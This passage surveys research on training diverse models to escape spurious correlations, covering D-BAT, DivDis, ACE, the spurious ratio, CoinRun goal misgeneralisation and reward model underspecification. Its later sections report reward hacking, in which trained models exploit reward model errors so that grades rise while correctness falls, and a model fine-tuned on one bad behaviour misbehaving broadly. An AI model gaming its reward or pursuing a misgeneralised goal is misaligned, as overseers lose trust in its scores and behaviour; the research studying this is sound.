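Benoit and colleagues then ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of them on Waterbirds with a complete correlation. All the pretraining used ImageNet. MoCo, MAE and DINO pretrain a network on images without labels.

| Architecture and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, better head |
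|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| Vision transformer, with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |

The best combination beat the second best by 10.5 points for D-BAT and 21.1 for DivDis. On Office-Home, the gaps were 17.3 points for D-BAT and 14.8 for DivDis. The best network there was the transformer pretrained with labels, which did badly with DivDis on Waterbirds.

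The Waterbirds results are better evidence about diversification than those on Office-Home. On Office-Home, the best two networks were already almost 15 points apart after ordinary training (75.9% and 61.2%), and D-BAT added only a few points to either. On Waterbirds, accuracy after ordinary training poorly predicted what a diversity loss would achieve. The MoCo network started highest but gained only half a point from D-BAT, while the MAE network gained over 43 points. ImageNet accuracy doesn't identify the right network either, since the MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet score.

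These are averages over only three runs, and some of them varied widely. DivDis with ResNet-50 scored 70.5% here but 82.4% in the original paper, which used a different copy of the data set and added altered versions of the pictures during training. Even so, the differences between networks are too large to ignore. All of these networks can presumably represent a classifier that uses the bird, so they must differ in how easily training finds it.

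### Why more hypotheses did not help

If a method trains two models and neither learns the intended hypothesis, training more might help. Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra hypotheses could close the gap between each method's second-best network and its best one.

| Data set and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
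| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

The D-BAT rows show the score of the best hypothesis so far, so the scores can't fall as models are added. On Waterbirds, the third, fourth and fifth models each scored only about 45%.

D-BAT's loss explains part of this. Suppose the first two models give "cow" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for an unlabelled picture. A third model that outputs 0.9 incurs a penalty of 1.71 for agreeing with the first model and 0.20 for disagreeing with the second, an average of 0.96. If it outputs 0.5, both penalties are 0.69. The third model therefore lowers its loss by outputting 0.5 rather than by finding another feature. This argument doesn't explain the results on Office-Home, which has 65 classes.

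DivDis did even worse with many heads, and its accuracy on Waterbirds had dropped by the time it had 64. Benoit and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the loss averaging over all pairs of heads. Under their general formula, each head's share of the diversity term shrinks in proportion to 2/K, where K is the number of heads, so its share with 64 heads is 1/32 of its share with two. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead of the average.

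Teney and colleagues found the opposite on their four-picture collages, where 96 models did better than 8. Their gradient penalty is summed over pairs of models, so it doesn't weaken as the collection grows. The tasks also differ. On the collages, a collection has to cover four separate features, and many of its models learn the easier ones, so two models can't be enough. Waterbirds has two main features and a single goal, so once one model uses the background and another uses the bird, a third adds little.

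Whether a larger collection of models helps seems to depend more on the number of features than on the choice of penalty. DivDis also improved on the collages when Lee and colleagues increased the number of heads from two to four. The gradient penalty gained almost nothing from a larger collection on the photographs of activities, where the labels could refer to the person or the place. The best of 8 models scored 66.8% and the best of 64 scored 67.1%.

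More hypotheses therefore help when the existing models have missed several features in the data that the network can learn, but they don't help a network find a feature that its inductive bias makes very hard to learn. The second-best networks may have had this problem.

### The second role of simplicity bias

Pagliardini and colleagues write that complex features are not better in themselves and that D-BAT should produce a diverse but simple set of hypotheses. D-BAT looks for the best hypothesis among the "top-k simplest", for some small k. In the cow example, the simplest hypothesis might be "green means cow" and the next simplest might use the animal's shape. A hypothesis that uses the background but makes an exception for every third cow on sand would be much further down the list.

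Simplicity bias has two roles in the argument for these methods. It explains why the default model uses the background, and it keeps the alternatives meaningful, because a network that can't use the simplest hypothesis will tend to learn another fairly simple one. If a method removed simplicity bias entirely, the second model could end up with any of the 1,024 ways to label ten pictures.

The order in which DivDis learns fits this account. In the two-coordinate task, Lee and colleagues saw both heads first learn much the same function that ordinary training produces. The heads separated into one classifier for each coordinate only after about 100 training steps. The diversity loss changed one simple solution into two others that were also simple.

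But simplicity bias doesn't always work in this second role. A network trained to disagree might keep using the background and memorise different answers for the unlabelled pictures, just as Shah and colleagues' networks memorised ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab.

Marty and colleagues' measure of simplicity suggests when this would happen. An arbitrary labelling of n pictures takes n bits to describe. If the animal's shape takes 10,000 more bits to learn than the background, memorising the labels is simpler than learning the shape for 1,000 unlabelled pictures, but not for 100,000. A large unlabelled set should therefore make the second model more likely to learn the animal's shape, although nobody has tested the prediction in this form.

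A second model can also disagree with the first in a simple but useless way, such as still using the background but reversing its answer on the unlabelled pictures. Simplicity bias favours this solution when telling the labelled and unlabelled pictures apart is easier than learning a different feature, and Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails in that case.

### Can pretraining do the same job?

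Benoit and colleagues show that the search needs a helpful bias, but not that the bias has to be towards simplicity. Pretraining is the obvious substitute, because a network that has learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object, including many kinds of bird, already represents features that a bird classifier can use. On Waterbirds, pretraining seems to have mattered more than any general preference for simple functions, since both methods did badly without pretraining. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) likewise treats model-class biases and feature simplicity as separate influences on which hypothesis a network learns, and argues that further biases are needed where several features predict the label.

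Pretraining isn't always necessary, however. D-BAT's gains on the digit-and-photograph images came from a small convolutional network without pretraining. Such a network's design already favours local visual patterns over arbitrary functions of the pixels, and that was apparently enough for it to find the vehicles.

Whether pretraining replaces simplicity bias depends on what "simple" means. Pretraining can't change the number of linear pieces a feature needs on the raw pixels, so by that measure the two biases are distinct. But if "simple" means quickly learned, pretraining makes the shape of a bird simpler for that network. Pretraining would then improve the order in which the network learns features, without removing its bias toward the simplest ones. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two descriptions, because none varies the strength of the simplicity bias while holding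 pretraining fixed.

Under either description, the methods need more than variety. *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines "rich" features as informative as well as diverse. Teney and colleagues point out that no inductive bias can be best for every task. Pretraining on everyday photographs helps a network find birds but may not help it find a collapsed lung, and a developer can't tell from the training accuracy whether the pretraining suits the task.

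## What the unlabelled data must contain

A network's inductive bias determines which hypotheses it can easily learn, and the unlabelled data determine which of those a diversity loss rewards. D-BAT and DivDis both compare the models' predictions on the unlabelled data. They can therefore separate two features only if some unlabelled inputs, such as an image of a cow on sand, combine the features in ways the training set does not.

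None of the three reasons for training diverse models guarantees that the unlabelled data contains inputs on which the models disagree. Simplicity bias concerns the learning algorithm, and the Rashomon set depends on the model class and the training data. Underspecification comes closer, because models that behave differently in deployment must disagree on some inputs there. But the developer needs those inputs, or similar ones, before deployment.

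### Colour and shape

Theorem 3.1 of Pagliardini and colleagues shows the requirement in its simplest form. Each input has a colour and a shape, each either 0 or 1, and in the training data both always equal the label. The theorem states that if the first model has learned to output the colour, D-BAT's second model will output the shape.

| Colour | Shape | In the training data? | First model | Second model | What fixes the second model's answer |
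|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | Training label |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | Training label |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | Disagreement |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | Disagreement |

The proof uses only the last two rows as unlabelled data. If p₂(y | c, s) is the probability that the second model gives to label y, the average agreement penalty is

−½ log p₂(0 | c = 1, s = 0) − ½ log p₂(1 | c = 0, s = 1)

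This is zero only if both probabilities are 1, in which case the second model's answers match the shape in all four rows. If the unlabelled data contained only the first two rows, neither term would appear in the penalty, and the second model could still use the colour.

One conflicting combination isn't enough either. Suppose the unlabelled pictures include cows on sand but no camels on grass. The second model then has to label a cow on sand "cow", but it can give a camel on grass either label. The second model could therefore classify by animal, or it could output "cow" for any picture that contains a cow or grass.

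The theorem also assumes only two labels and two features. With two labels, ruling out the one predicted from colour leaves only the one predicted from shape, but with ten digits that each have their own colour, it leaves nine, and something besides the penalty has to favour the right one. D-BAT still reached 90.2% on coloured digits, presumably because the network's inductive bias favoured shape once the penalty discouraged the use of colour.

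### How often the features should conflict

Benoit and colleagues use the spurious ratio to measure the conflict between the spurious and true hypotheses. It is the share of examples in a data set that both hypotheses label the same way. The ratio is 1 if the spurious feature always indicates the right label, 0.5 if it carries no information about the label, and 0 if it always indicates the wrong label.

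Their Proposition 1 shows that D-BAT and DivDis need different ratios. It uses a version of the two-coordinate task from the DivDis paper, in which the points lie in a square and the models are straight lines through its centre. The true boundary is vertical, but a horizontal boundary works equally well on the training points because they fill only the upper left and lower right quadrants. The proposition establishes which boundary the second model will learn if the first has learned the horizontal one. Its result for DivDis applies to a sequential version that trains one model after the other, as D-BAT does.

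With a spurious ratio of 0, all the unlabelled points lie in the other two quadrants. The true classifier and a label-swapped copy of the first model both disagree with the first model on all of these points. The swapped copy gets every training point wrong, so D-BAT finds the true boundary. DivDis trains for independence from the first model, which here means agreeing with it on half the unlabelled points. The true classifier agrees with it on none, so it gets the highest possible mutual information penalty. DivDis instead finds the diagonal boundary, which correctly classifies 75% of points spread evenly over the square.

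With a ratio of 0.5, the unlabelled points cover all four quadrants equally. The true classifier now agrees with the first model on half of them, and DivDis finds it. But D-BAT also penalises agreement on points that look just like training points, so it returns the first model with its labels swapped, which is wrong on all the training data and on half the square.

That last result holds even though D-BAT also tries to fit the training labels, because the proof assumes that models output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A single agreement then adds −log 0, which is infinite, to the loss, so no training error can outweigh it. Real networks give less extreme outputs, and the result depends on the weight α, but Benoit and colleagues saw the same behaviour in experiments with a large α.

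Between these ratios, DivDis's boundary turns gradually from the diagonal to the vertical. If β is its angle to the horizontal and r is the spurious ratio, then

cot β = (1 − 2r) / (1 − r)

At r = 0.25, for example, the angle is 56 degrees and the boundary correctly classifies 83% of the square. Small neural networks behaved much like the straight lines. At ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, D-BAT made them misclassify training points, while DivDis did not. The proposition doesn't cover the original DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in experiments it also found the true boundary at a ratio of 0.5 and missed it at 0.

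This helps to settle a dispute between the methods' designers. Lee and colleagues object that two models can disagree everywhere and still use the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure", because it selected the diagonal boundary in their test. But they took their unlabelled points only from the two conflicting quadrants, where the ratio is 0, while Lee and colleagues had used points from all four. Each loss works on the mixture its designers chose.

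### The same test on images

Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on the digit-and-photograph images, with digit and vehicle completely correlated in the training set. They varied the ratio, meaning the share of unlabelled images that had the same pairing. As in the square, D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Moving away from the best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1. Tuning α separately for each ratio or training more models didn't change the pattern. Images that join a digit to a garment gave similar results.

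The effect was much weaker on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the label and gender was the spurious feature. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, sequential | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method again scores best where the proposition predicts, but scores at ratios of 0 and 0.5 differ by less than two points. Having no conflicting pictures lowers scores by 10 to 13 points. On these photographs, then, having conflicts in the unlabelled data matters far more than having them at the frequency that suits the loss.

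The developer doesn't know the spurious ratio, because calculating it requires the true labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two losses according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio. If the first model has learned the spurious feature, the ratio is that model's accuracy on the unlabelled data, so labelling 100 randomly chosen examples would estimate it to within about ten percentage points. Collecting data with a chosen ratio is harder, because someone has to know the spurious feature already. Lee and colleagues knew it when they balanced their chest X-rays between patients with and without drains.

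### Changing the data changes the best network

The spurious ratio of a data set also depends on the network, since two networks can learn different spurious features from the same training set. Benoit and colleagues demonstrate this with the two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes from their agreement-score experiment. They chose two spurious labellings. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) learns one more readily, while ResNet18, a convolutional network, learns the other more readily. The MLP lacks the built-in preference for local patterns that convolutional networks have.

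The training set contained only photographs on which both spurious labellings matched the true one. The researchers kept it fixed and ran D-BAT with two different unlabelled sets.

| Unlabelled set | Spurious ratio, MLP's labelling | Spurious ratio, ResNet18's labelling | MLP accuracy (%) | ResNet18 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 55.4 | 77.0 |

Each network does well when its preferred labelling is always wrong on the unlabelled data, which is the ratio that suits D-BAT. When that labelling is right half the time, the network does little better than chance. The test photographs came from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so the fair comparison is between the two networks on the same set. When the researchers changed set A into set B in steps, one network gradually lost its advantage to the other.

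A vision transformer and ResNet18 gave a less extreme result. On the set designed to suit the transformer, it scored 76.4% and ResNet18 scored 58.1%. On the other set, the transformer scored 68.1% and ResNet18 scored 79.0%. The researchers built all these sets to produce a reversal, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens with ordinary data. But the best pretrained network for one unlabelled collection may not be the best for another.

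### Unlabelled data from another source

In D-BAT's main experiments, the unlabelled inputs came from the test distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried inputs from other distributions. The table shows how many percentage points D-BAT gained over ordinary training in each case.

| Task | The other unlabelled inputs | Gain with test inputs | Gain with other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digits missing from the training set, in random colours | 77.9 | 63.0 |
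| Digit and garment | The same digits with other garments | 41.9 | 36.1 |
| Digit and vehicle | The same digits with frogs, cats and other objects | 23.3 | 8.0 |
| Tumours (Camelyon17) | Tissue from a different hospital | 12.8 | 8.5 |
| Everyday objects (Office-Home) | Artistic images | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The two gains for coloured digits aren't strictly comparable, because one experiment used ten digits and the other five. The tumour result is encouraging for practical use, since D-BAT kept two thirds of its gain without any images from the test hospital.

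Accuracy on the images with vehicles was 58.0% with the other inputs and 73.3% with test inputs, compared with 50% by chance. Training on a picture of a frog next to a zero can make the second model less likely to use the digit, but it can't help the model learn to tell cars from trucks because the picture contains no vehicle.

The frogs may also have led the second model to the new shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues warn about, which is to keep using the digit but reverse its answers on any image that doesn't look like training data. If the labelled cows were photographed with a phone in daylight and the unlabelled ones with a wildlife camera at night, for example, a network can tell the two sets apart just by how dark the pictures are.

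Test inputs make this shortcut much harder to learn on the digit-and-vehicle images. A zero joined to a truck differs from the training images only in its combination of parts, so a network has to recognise the vehicle to detect the difference. The best unlabelled data therefore combine the features in new ways but otherwise look as much like the training data as possible. Data taken from another source for convenience often come from a different camera or have a different style but contain the usual combinations of features.

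### Altering the training images

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid collecting such data. Teney and colleagues' original gradient penalty needs only the training images, but it works by making models respond to different parts of the input. *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this may be a disadvantage when two features occupy the same area, such as an object's colour and shape.

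Pagliardini and colleagues tried to generate the unlabelled inputs by searching for small changes to each training example that would make the two models disagree. This worked for points in a plane but not for images. A change too small to see can flip a deep network's prediction, so the search usually finds a disagreement unrelated to the features the models use.

Blurring the images is a larger alteration. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classifies satellite photographs with spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Five small heads attached to a frozen network learn to label sharp images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones, which make up about 30% of each training batch.

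They chose blur after testing how various alterations affected five separately trained networks. The uncertainty of the average prediction, measured as entropy, was 0.08 on unaltered images, 0.10 after a quarter turn and 0.75 after strong blurring. The networks also disagreed more on blurred images. Random noise had nearly as large an effect, but blur preserves the broad layout of the scene.

The method improved detection of unfamiliar images. Three transformer-based networks with five heads each distinguished one collection of aerial photographs from the training distribution with an AUC of 97.1 (out of 100), up from 95.1 when the heads were trained without the disagreement term. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. With convolutional networks, the AUC gain was under one point.

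Anumasa and colleagues did not test whether the heads learned different features under a spurious correlation, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Blurring a picture of a cow on grass leaves the cow on grass, so it creates none of the missing combinations. A network can also easily tell a blurred image from a sharp one, so it may take the shortcut described in the D-BAT paper. The method assumes that disagreement should be encouraged on inputs where ordinary networks already disagree, but when those networks share a strong bias, they agree on the very inputs where a developer would want different predictions.

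### Difficult examples and unknown objects

At the scale of ImageNet, Rubinstein and colleagues replace the unlabelled data with difficult training examples. If ℓₙ is the ensemble's loss on example n and ℓ̄ is the average loss in the current batch, the disagreement term for that example has the weight

ℓₙ / ℓ̄²

The average weight in a batch is 1/ℓ̄, so it rises from 0.5 to 2 as the average loss falls from 2 to 0.5. Disagreement therefore matters little early in training, when a high loss mostly means that the models haven't learned much yet.

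This assumes that difficult examples are ambiguous ones. The only support for this comes from ImageNet-R, a separate test set of artistic renditions, where one of the pictures the trained models disagreed on most was a drawing labelled "cowboy hat" that could equally be a "comic book". If a few cows in the training set stand on sand, networks that classify by background will find those pictures difficult, and disagreeing about them will separate the animal from the background. If animal and background are completely correlated, there are no such pictures. The difficult examples might then be cows half hidden by tall grass, and disagreeing about those would not separate the two features.

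Rubinstein and colleagues also ran D-BAT and DivDis on ImageNet with separate unlabelled data, and found that the choice of those data had little influence on the results. Neither loss produced much disagreement in this setting. On lightly corrupted photographs, five models trained with either loss gave an average of only 1.04 different answers per image, where 1 would mean that all five agreed. The unlabelled data can hardly matter if the models barely respond to the diversity loss, so this result need not contradict the experiments on the spurious ratio. ImageNet also has no known feature that is completely correlated with the labels.

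Large unlabelled collections raise another problem, because many of their images may belong to none of the classes. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, turn this to use. They train several heads with a mutual information penalty like that of DivDis, and treat the images on which the heads disagree as outliers. Each image's consensus score is the average over all pairs of heads of

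exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)

where ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two heads' class probabilities. The score is 1 if two heads agree completely and e⁻² ≈ 0.14 if they are certain of different classes. Images with low scores then count for less when the main classifier learns from the unlabelled data.

The method is meant to protect a classifier from irrelevant images, and it assumes that heads will agree about images that belong to a known class. A picture of a cow on sand breaks this assumption if one head classifies it by the animal and another by the background. The method would then give less weight to a picture that DivDis would ask a person to label. A developer can't tell from disagreement alone whether an image is irrelevant or shows a known object in a new setting.

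### Generating the missing combinations

Scimeca and colleagues try to create the missing combinations with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images like those it was trained on. They used the simple drawings and the photographs of faces from the earlier experiments that tested which shortcuts networks choose. They trained the model only on images in which all the features were completely correlated, such as drawings where each shape always had the same colour. Some of the generated images nevertheless combined a shape with a colour it never had in the training images.

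How often this happened depended on the length of training. After very little training, the model produced many new combinations but poor images, while long training made the images near-perfect but mostly repeats of the old combinations. The useful period was roughly 10 to 100 passes through the data for the drawings and 450 to 800 for the faces.

The researchers then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on about 100,000 generated images, and compared them with ensembles trained to disagree on real images with new combinations of features. They classed each network by the feature that best predicted its answers when the features conflicted. Without a diversity loss, every network relied on colour for the drawings and on ethnicity for the faces. The ranges in the table cover five diversity losses.

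| Images for disagreement | Drawings: networks that left colour (%) | Drawings: held-out accuracy (%) | Faces: networks that left ethnicity (%) | Faces: held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| Real | 1–16 | 73–87 | 6–38 | 80–87 |
| Generated | 4–11 | 76–92 | 2–23 | 76–84 |

Generated images worked about as well as real ones for the drawings but less well for the faces. The two kinds of ensemble were within 5% of each other on most measures of how much their predictions varied, so ensembles with similar variety in their predictions did not necessarily use features similarly. Even with real images, most networks kept the feature they would have used anyway, and average accuracy fell on held-out images with the usual combinations. Choosing a single network afterwards could avoid some of that loss.

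The method assumes that the diffusion model will treat colour and shape as separate features even though they always appear together in its training images. Nothing in those images requires this, so it has to come from the model's own inductive bias. The developer also has to stop training the diffusion model at the right time. For the drawings, Scimeca and colleagues could count the new combinations with a classifier trained on every combination of features. A developer wouldn't have that classifier, so the researchers suggest using the ensemble's diversity and its accuracy on ordinary held-out images as a guide instead.

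## Do the premises hold for AI goals and for large pretrained models?

An agent can face the same ambiguity as a cow classifier. If the intended goal and an easier one earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which goal the agent will pursue in a new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, adopted diverse-hypothesis training as a possible remedy.

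### Running past the coin

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids monsters and lava and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" are completely correlated.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, hardly more often than a program that moved or jumped right at random (55.5%). In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was behind the agent.

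A developer who knows which two goals coincide in training can easily fix the problem by varying the training data to separate them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere. Diversification is meant for cases where developers don't know what to vary or can't vary it.

### Concept extrapolation and ACE

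Stuart Armstrong, a cofounder of the Oxford company Aligned AI, treats such failures as a problem of "concept extrapolation". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context to a more general one. It is meant to solve "model splintering", in which the features or concepts a model relies on shift as the world changes. In a series of posts also called *Concept Extrapolation*, Armstrong argues that training data are always insufficient, so an aligned AI would have to extrapolate.

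Aligned AI's method is ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. In an early demonstration, the labelled images showed smiling faces above a red bar and frowning faces above a blue one. The colour of a bar is much simpler than a facial expression, but the company reported that ACE found a classifier for each. One reader asked how this could work without much pretraining or knowledge of the subject, and how anyone could tell that the second classifier used the expression.

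*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a benchmark the company also released. Each image is a face with a word written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of word and expression. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the two conflict (one minus the spurious ratio). An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the word and one for the expression.

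The benchmark scores algorithms by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and by average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30%. ACE reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the range. An average of 75% is easy to reach, because two classifiers that both rely on the word score 100% on the word and 50% on the expression.

A commenter objected that the task looked more like clustering than like coping with unfamiliar data. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and use the labelled images to identify the two familiar groups. The two ways of assigning the labels "happy" and "sad" to the other two groups then give the two classifiers.

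The commenters also discussed whether to let an algorithm crop the images so that one classifier receives only the word. One commenter considered this cheating on a benchmark but would want a safety product to include such knowledge. Aligned AI replied that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a tool for engineers who already know their domain and monitor a model in use.

In CoinRun, ACE recorded the first 50 time steps of 50 new levels, without any rewards. It then proposed two reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person looked at two images, each with a high score under one of the functions, and chose between them. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward.

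| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5 |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4 |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7 |

Some of the ACE agent's gain may come from its extra practice in the new levels, which the ordinary agent didn't have. But practice at going right wouldn't explain why the ACE agent turned back for the coin in the level where the ordinary agent stayed at the wall. Armstrong and colleagues give one score per agent, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

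### How ACE works

For several years nobody outside the company could check the method. Armstrong and colleagues called it proprietary, and Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that a patent was pending. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version for classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

Like DivDis, it trains several heads on the labelled data and uses unlabelled data to separate them. The developer first sets a lower bound on the mix rate. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures of cows and camels, two heads and a bound of 10%. For each picture x, the algorithm calculates

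p₁(cow | x) × p₂(camel | x)

which is the probability that the first head answers "cow" and the second "camel". It picks the five pictures with the highest values and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same with five pictures for the opposite pair of answers, and puts no pressure on the rest.

If the heads give "cow" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for a cow on sand, the product is 0.36. If both give 0.9 for a cow on grass, the product is only 0.09, so the algorithm is more likely to pick the cow on sand. ACE amplifies small differences that the heads already have, so presumably it works best when those differences reflect the two features.

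Daniels and colleagues prove that the intended pair of classifiers minimizes the disagreement loss whenever the bound is no higher than the true mix rate. The pair minimizes D-BAT's loss only if the two features conflict on every unlabelled input, and DivDis's loss only if the features are independent. These conditions agree with Benoit and colleagues' results on the spurious ratio.

On six data sets with a complete correlation, ACE with a 10% bound did best at a mix rate of 10%. With a 50% bound, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. The choice of bound therefore matters a lot, and the researchers' rule for inferring it from validation loss used a threshold they had picked knowing the true rates.

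### Reward models are underspecified

Underspecification is the easiest premise to test on language models, because developers often train them with reward models. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, and in the usual form it gives answer 2 a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁))

of being the better one, where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. This changes the kind of answers it writes, so the reward model soon has to judge answers unlike those it learned from.

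*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether equally accurate reward models still agree at that point. D'Amour and Heller, who had worked on the original underspecification paper, were on the team. The team pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

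The largest reward models for summaries of online posts judged 71.4% of held-out pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and this difference persisted in larger models.

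The researchers also averaged the scores of five reward models and used the average to pick the best of several summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 90% of the time when the five models came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also rated the ensembles' results higher, but its ratings showed more signs of reward hacking, in which the trained model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

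Some errors appeared in every ensemble member. When the reward model scored helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward model scored factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The members shared these preferences, as the BERT models did on passive sentences, but here they did so even with different pretraining seeds.

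Work from 2025 and 2026 supports both findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble removes independent errors, but that training against it still leads to the wrong behaviour if the members share a bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models graded another model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the grades kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with a single grader.

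Shared errors also make disagreement an unreliable sign of error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty from the variance among ten reward models that all start from the same Gemma model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work in which such estimates were only weakly related to actual errors, partly because the ensemble members came from one language model.

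Using different base models produces larger differences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained two of these models on the same preferences. The one based on Google's Gemma ranked forms of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma to words about relationships.

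They then trained their own reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training and narrowed from there, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. These tests covered one-word answers and small models, but the pattern is systematic. Comparing two base models reveals it, but retraining one base model with new seeds probably would not.

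The underspecification premise therefore holds up well for reward models. But these studies vary only seeds and base models and don't train reward models to disagree, so they can't show whether a diversity loss would expose the models' shared bias toward lists. Held-out accuracy also may not identify the best reward model, since *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that accuracy alone may not predict how much a language model's reward improves in training.

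### Which features do language models prefer?

No one seems to have directly tested simplicity bias on a current large language model, using text in which two features of known difficulty both predict every label. The closest test is Lee and colleagues' version of MultiNLI, on which models trained in the ordinary way did badly once words such as "never" stopped predicting the label. That is one data set, and they didn't measure how simple the two features were.

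Newer studies show that large models still rely on superficial cues. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes models that, when asked whether one sentence implies another, tend to answer yes if the two share many words. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on this task makes models rely more on word frequency. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features of answers, such as extra length, correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

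None of the cues in these studies predicts every training label. A model may use a cue because it is simple, common in the training data, or made prominent by pretraining, and the studies don't separate these causes.

Pretraining seems to change which features are easy to learn. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026), researchers trained GPT-2, a language model pretrained on text, on CIFAR-10 photographs with completely random labels. Its internal representations still grouped photographs of the same class together, much more than those of an untrained copy. The labels contained no information about the classes, so the difference must come from pretraining. However, the groups appeared in a two-dimensional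 projection, which can exaggerate them.

This fits the large effect of pretraining on DivDis and D-BAT, and it means that a feature's simplicity in raw text or pixels poorly predicts what a pretrained model will learn. For example, fine-tuning a model on one bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, as Owain Evans, director of TruthfulAI, explained in an interview published by Qureshi (2026). "Behave badly in this task" and "behave badly everywhere" both fit the training examples, and the model can learn the second. Without an independent measure of simplicity, calling the second rule simpler for a pretrained model only restates the result.

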